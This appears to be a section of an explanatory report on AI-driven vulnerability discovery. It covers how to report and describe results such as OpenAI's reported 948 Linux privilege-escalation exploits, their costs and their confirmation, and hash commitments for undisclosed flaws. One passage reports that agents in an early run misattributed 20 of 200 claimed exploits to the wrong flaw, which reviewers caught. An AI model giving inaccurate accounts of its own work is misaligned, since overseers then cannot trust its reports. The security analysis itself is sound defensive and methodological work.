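Anyone who uses AI to find flaws should confirm each one before reporting it. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that hosts free software for cloud computing, advises reporters to give their scanner the project's current threat model, which sets out the attacks the software is meant to resist. They should also check that their demonstration of the flaw works and shows a vulnerability rather than an ordinary bug, and include a fix they have tested. Patch the Planet's engineers do much the same and also remove duplicates and correct the severity rating before a maintainer sees the report.

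Some evidence supports sending fixes. In an early count from Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), projects had merged 37 of 64 proposed code changes (58%) but had closed only 19 of 51 issues (37%) with a fix. The comparison wasn't controlled, and some of the changes added tests or tools instead of repairing flaws. Nobody has tested the effect of requiring a proof, but it should at least spare maintainers reports of flaws that the reporter can't reproduce.

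Reporters should also agree with the maintainers on how quickly to send reports. Sending 100 confirmed flaws to a project that can fix five a month mostly creates a backlog, and some of those flaws may become public unfixed when the disclosure deadline passes.

Companies that pay for searches should also pay for the work that follows. Pesoli and colleagues argue that whoever runs the search should pay to check the findings and prepare patches, leaving maintainers only the final review and release. Lbath and colleagues want bounty programs and other funders to spend more on review, patches and older versions than on further findings. Both proposals are untested. A bounty program could try one by holding back part of each reward until the project releases a fix, though reporters would then wait longer for full payment when a maintainer is slow.

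Funders should also track which projects receive the reports. Mosk studied outside researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software. After those firms got Mythos Preview, these researchers reported 57% fewer flaws to them and about two and a half times as many to other vendors. If this happens elsewhere, the projects that most need money to review reports and fix flaws will be the ones without the best AI tools.

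## How to state a result without overstating it

Defenders who decide what to scan, fix or pay for often know an AI result only from a headline. In November 2026, many headlines were about OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, first writes that the system "found and fixed nearly 1,000 vulnerability loopholes", but later that it drafted candidate patches for people to review. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, also describes draft patches as finished fixes. A draft patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it. OpenAI's own announcement, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, is more careful, claiming only that the system "validated and generated patches for" 948 flaws.

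### The questions to ask

A reader needs the answers to eight questions to judge a claim like this.

| Question | OpenAI's Linux run |
|---|---|
| What did the system achieve? | Working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, on test machines |
| On what target, and with which protections? | The latest kernel in a common desktop version of Linux, with standard protections on |
| Out of how many tries? | 2,308 candidate findings |
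| With what human help? | Staff built and corrected the system, and they review each result before reporting it |
| At what full cost? | $1,213,430 for the model, plus staff time |
| Who confirmed it? | OpenAI's reviewers, with unnamed outside experts consulted on the techniques |
| Compared with what, at the same budget? | GPT-5.6 Sol found about a fifth as many in July, which is a fair comparison only if the budgets were equal |
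| Which model, and when? | GPT-6 Cyber, in mid-October 2026 |

Security researchers were making some of the mistakes behind these questions long before language models could find flaws. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) describes ten common pitfalls and reports at least three in each of 30 papers from leading conferences. The pitfalls include comparing a system with a weak alternative, testing it only in a laboratory, and letting information from the test leak into training. The Linux run avoids such a leak for any flaw unknown when OpenAI trained the model, but it was a laboratory test with no defender watching the machines.

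### What the agents achieved

*OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a run with several stages. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read those parts and produced 2,308 candidate findings within 12 hours. A third tried to trigger each one on an isolated virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724, or 75%. Further agents built 1,169 working exploits from the most promising findings. OpenAI grouped the exploits that used the same flaw and counted 948 distinct flaws.

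The agents therefore suspected 2,308 flaws, reproduced 1,724 and exploited 948, and they used none of them in an attack. Writers can avoid a lot of confusion by choosing the verb that matches each number. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) does this well in its report on earlier work by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic. It credits Carlini with five Linux vulnerabilities and says that a person still had to check hundreds of potential crashes. Calling those crashes vulnerabilities would have overstated the result, because nobody yet knew whether they were.

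A percentage can also mislead when duplicates have been removed from only one of the two numbers behind it. Dividing 948 by 2,308 gives 41%, which is the minimum share of candidates that led to an exploit. The true share may be higher because OpenAI removed duplicates from the 948, but some may remain among the 2,308. If each of the 1,169 exploits came from a different candidate, the share was 51%. The 1,724 reproduced findings may also include duplicates and so represent fewer than 1,724 distinct flaws.

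One exploit can also depend on several flaws. Anthropic describes a browser exploit by Mythos Preview that combined four. The number of exploits can therefore be higher or lower than the number of flaws behind them, and a report should give both numbers.

An exploit can also work for a different reason than its builder thinks. In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them took control of the machine through a different zero-day from the one assigned. Those 20 exploits were real, but a patch for the assigned flaw would not have stopped them. The count of distinct flaws could also have been wrong, because two exploits credited to different flaws might have used the same one. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw.

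Times need the same care as counts. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) and Markovic's account both report that reproducing the 1,724 findings took 30 hours. Building the exploits was a separate stage, but the article's headline suggests that the agents built every exploit in that time.

### The attacker's starting point, the target and the fixes

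All 948 exploits are local privilege escalations, which turn an ordinary account on a machine into one with full control, known as root. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, so a stranger on the internet can't break in with one of these exploits alone. This requirement is the most important fact missing from a headline about "ways to gain root access", because few readers outside the field know what root access is or where the attacker has to start.

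The agents tested their exploits on one common desktop system, so the run doesn't show that all 948 flaws threaten every Linux device. OpenAI chose the kernel because it runs in phones, cloud servers and supercomputers used by billions of people, but a phone or server may leave out the affected component or stop ordinary users from reaching it. The run also doesn't justify estimating the total number of flaws by assuming that the other 93% of the code has as many per line. The agents chose the 7% because ordinary users could reach it, so flaws elsewhere may be harder to exploit.

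The number of flaws fixed is separate from the number found. OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for each flaw, and security researchers review the patch, the exploit and the proposed severity rating before anything goes to Linux's maintainers. Fikar points out in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* that the maintainers then have to examine the patches and decide whether to accept them. OpenAI says that they are "moving quickly". Anyone who repeats this should add how many flaws OpenAI had reported, how many the maintainers had confirmed and how many they had fixed. These numbers all differ from 948 and change from week to week, so each needs a date.

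Fadilpašić adds that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed. If other people started those discussions before the run, OpenAI's agents made fewer than 948 new discoveries. If OpenAI's own reports started them, that number is unaffected, but attackers may have learned where to look before users had a fix.

### What the run cost

Dividing $1,213,430 by 948 gives a cost of about $1,280 per distinct flaw exploited. OpenAI calls this the cost per exploit, but the cost per working exploit was about $1,038. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, correctly gives the $1,280 figure as a cost per vulnerability.

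The figure of $1,280 per flaw covers only the use of the model. If an expert at $150 an hour needs four hours to check each exploit and its patch, the cost rises by $600 to $1,880. That total still leaves out the staff time spent designing the system, the earlier trials, and the maintainers' time, which OpenAI doesn't fully pay for.

The $1,280 average from this run also doesn't mean that someone can get a Linux exploit on request for that amount. The agents could use any flaw they found in a large amount of code, so someone who needs a flaw in one particular component might spend far more and find nothing. An attacker who would accept any single flaw could stop at the first success and spend much less than $1.2 million, but would still need a capable model, and OpenAI restricts this one.

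Claims about human help should be as specific as claims about money. OpenAI gives a good example in its account of how Trail of Bits' engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up an automated testing lab. The engineers set the objectives and refined the prompts, and the system then decided where to expand its search and which weak candidates to drop. Describing this division of work is much more informative than just calling the system "autonomous". The setup took less than a day. Trail of Bits estimates that the same work would ordinarily take at least several weeks by hand, though this is an expert's guess and not a timed comparison.

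### Comparisons with earlier models

In June 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber had produced 24 local privilege escalation exploits for Linux. The October figure is almost 40 times as high, but the model did not necessarily become 40 times better. The Hacker News explains that OpenAI had also turned the earlier process into an automated system with several stages. That system and higher spending may each account for some of the improvement.

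A better comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fikar reports that the October model found about five times as many of these flaws as Sol had in July, even though maintainers had kept fixing the kernel in the meantime. This is impressive if the two runs used the same harness and budget. If the July run had only a fifth of the budget, the two models found about the same number of flaws per dollar, though the new model would probably still be somewhat better because flaws usually get harder to find as a search continues.

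The claim should also include the model's name and the date, since next month's model may do much better. OpenAI's announcement referred only to an upcoming model. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), based on an Axios report, calls it GPT-6 Cyber, while Fikar calls it GPT-5.6 Cyber. Fikar also reports 219 working demonstrations of information leaks, while OpenAI reports 291, so two digits were probably swapped. These slips are minor, but the next writer may copy them. It is safer to take names and numbers from the organization that did the work, and to use other reports to see what it left out.

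### Who confirmed which part

OpenAI examined a sample of 166 exploits and found ten exploitation techniques that its researchers had not seen before. It showed the techniques to outside experts on the Linux kernel, who had not seen them either. Their response supports the claim that the techniques are new, but it doesn't confirm that there were 948 exploits or how serious the flaws are. Writing that "outside experts confirmed the results" would wrongly imply that it does.

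The experts are also unnamed, so outsiders can't ask them what they saw or whether they have ties to OpenAI. On the evidence scale that Lbath and colleagues use, a result that rests only on its developer's report gets the lowest grade. The grade would rise once maintainers publish fixes that outsiders can match to OpenAI's claims. Until then, a writer should use "OpenAI reports". That wording doesn't imply the company is wrong. Its account includes the 20 mistaken exploits, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out.

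### Three versions of the same result

An overstated version might read, "AI can now break into any Linux computer for $1,280, and OpenAI has already fixed nearly 1,000 of the holes." But the agents tested one desktop system, and an attacker needs access to the machine first. The $1,280 is the average model cost in a $1.2 million search. The agents drafted patches, which maintainers still had to judge. A reader who believed the overstated version might panic about strangers breaking in and wrongly assume the flaws were gone.

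The sentence "OpenAI's AI found some Linux bugs, but most of its suspicions led nowhere and the rest work only for people who are already logged in" would understate the result. At least 41% of the candidates led to a working exploit, and the agents reproduced 75%. Hundreds of the findings that led to no such exploit were therefore still real defects, and some leaked information. "Only for people who are already logged in" is also misleading, because an intruder may get an ordinary account with a stolen password or through another flaw, and then use one of these exploits to take full control. On a computer shared by many people, any user could do so.

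An accurate statement of the result would be: "OpenAI reports that in mid-October 2026 its AI agents built working exploits for 948 distinct flaws in the latest Linux kernel, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of a test machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, not counting staff time. Linux's maintainers decide which of the agents' patches to accept."

A headline can be accurate without including all these details. Kovacs' headline attributes the result to "OpenAI Research", so readers know who made the claim and that it came from research rather than an attack. The headline leaves out the need for an account, which the first paragraph should mention.

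### Why understatement is also an error

Understating a result can leave defenders unprepared, even if it seems cautious. If maintainers believe that AI systems report only invented flaws, they may ignore a report of a real one.

A program can still have flaws after a scan finds none. Suppose a scanner has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others. It will miss every flaw about 3% of the time if the program has ten, and 49% of the time if it has two. A scan that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that the program doesn't have ten such flaws, but weak evidence that it doesn't have two. In practice the chances are not independent, because one blind spot can hide a whole group of flaws, so an empty scan is even less reassuring. AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl after two other companies' scanners had reported none.

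When a scan finds no vulnerabilities, a good report states that result along with the model, the date, the budget and the software version. "The software is secure" and "the model can't find vulnerabilities" both claim more than the evidence supports. The model may be able to find vulnerabilities but have failed because the harness was poor, the safeguards blocked the work or the tester stopped too early.

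A claim that was accurate when it was made can also mislead later. In June 2026 it was correct to say that OpenAI had reported 24 of these Linux exploits, but by November that figure was a very poor guide to what its models could do. Stenberg's complaints about invented reports to curl were fair in 2025 but no longer described what curl received in 2026. Writers should put the date of the test in the sentence, especially when quoting a skeptic whose opinion may have changed. Results from an older model show what that model could do, but they are weak evidence of what newer models can't do.

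### Letting others check without helping attackers

A company that can't release 948 working exploits because the flaws are unfixed can still give skeptics full counts, including how many candidates it discarded, how many flaws it reported, and how many of those the maintainers accepted, rejected and fixed. These counts help attackers very little if they cover a program as large as Linux. Counts for a small component are riskier, because attackers who learn that it has 30 unfixed flaws know where to search.

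Naming the people who confirmed a finding also does users no harm. According to OpenAI's October account of the PHP flaws, Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and the security company Wiz independently discovered and reported both flaws. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before disclosure. A skeptic therefore has several organizations to ask. Wiz's evidence is especially useful because Wiz found the flaws itself rather than just reviewing Calif's work.

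A company can withhold technical details until users have had time to install a fix, but it should promise a date or an event that ends the delay. Otherwise, no one can hold it to a promise to publish later. OpenAI withheld the details of its new Linux techniques for safety reasons, which is sensible. But an end date is harder to set for a technique than for a single flaw, because the technique may still work on other flaws after one is fixed.

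**Commitments.** The hashes that Anthropic published in April 2026 let it prove later that it already had some of Mythos Preview's undisclosed findings. Cryptographers call this a commitment. To make one, a company writes a document m that describes the flaw, adds a long random string r, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. When users have had time to install the fix, the company publishes r and m, and anyone can compute the hash and check that it matches c.

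The random string prevents guessing. If m contained only the number of the faulty line in the Linux kernel, someone could hash all 40 million or so line numbers within a minute on an ordinary computer and see which one matched. With 256 random bits added, they would also have to try 2<sup>256</sup> possible strings, which no computer can do.

The hashed document should give the flaw's location, its severity rating, the software version, the model's name and the input that triggers the flaw, so that the company can't later change any of these details to make the result look better. The company should publish the hash in a public archive or another place that records a reliable date the company can't edit.

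A dishonest company could still commit to 10,000 guesses and reveal only the 948 that turned out to be right. To prevent this, companies should state the total number of commitments at the start and reveal all of them by a deadline, including the wrong ones. Even then, someone else has to confirm that each flaw is real.

A company with hundreds of findings can commit to all of them with a single hash and still reveal them one at a time. It hashes each document with its own random string, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. For 948 findings this takes ten rounds. To reveal one finding, the company publishes the document, its random string and up to ten neighboring hashes. Anyone can then recompute the final hash, while the other 947 findings stay secret. This structure, called a Merkle tree, suits a large set of flaws that maintainers fix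 at different times.

An outside reviewer could test the whole claim by confidentially checking a random sample of the findings. The company first commits to its list of 948 findings, and the reviewer then picks 50 at random. If all 50 hold up, the reviewer can be 95% confident that at least 94% of the full list is real. The calculation fails if the company chooses the 50 itself, or if it knows the sample before committing to the list and can remove weak findings from it.

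At four hours per finding, the reviewer would need 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. Checking all 948 would take almost two years. At the same $150 an hour, the 200-hour audit would add about $30,000 to a run that cost $1.2 million.
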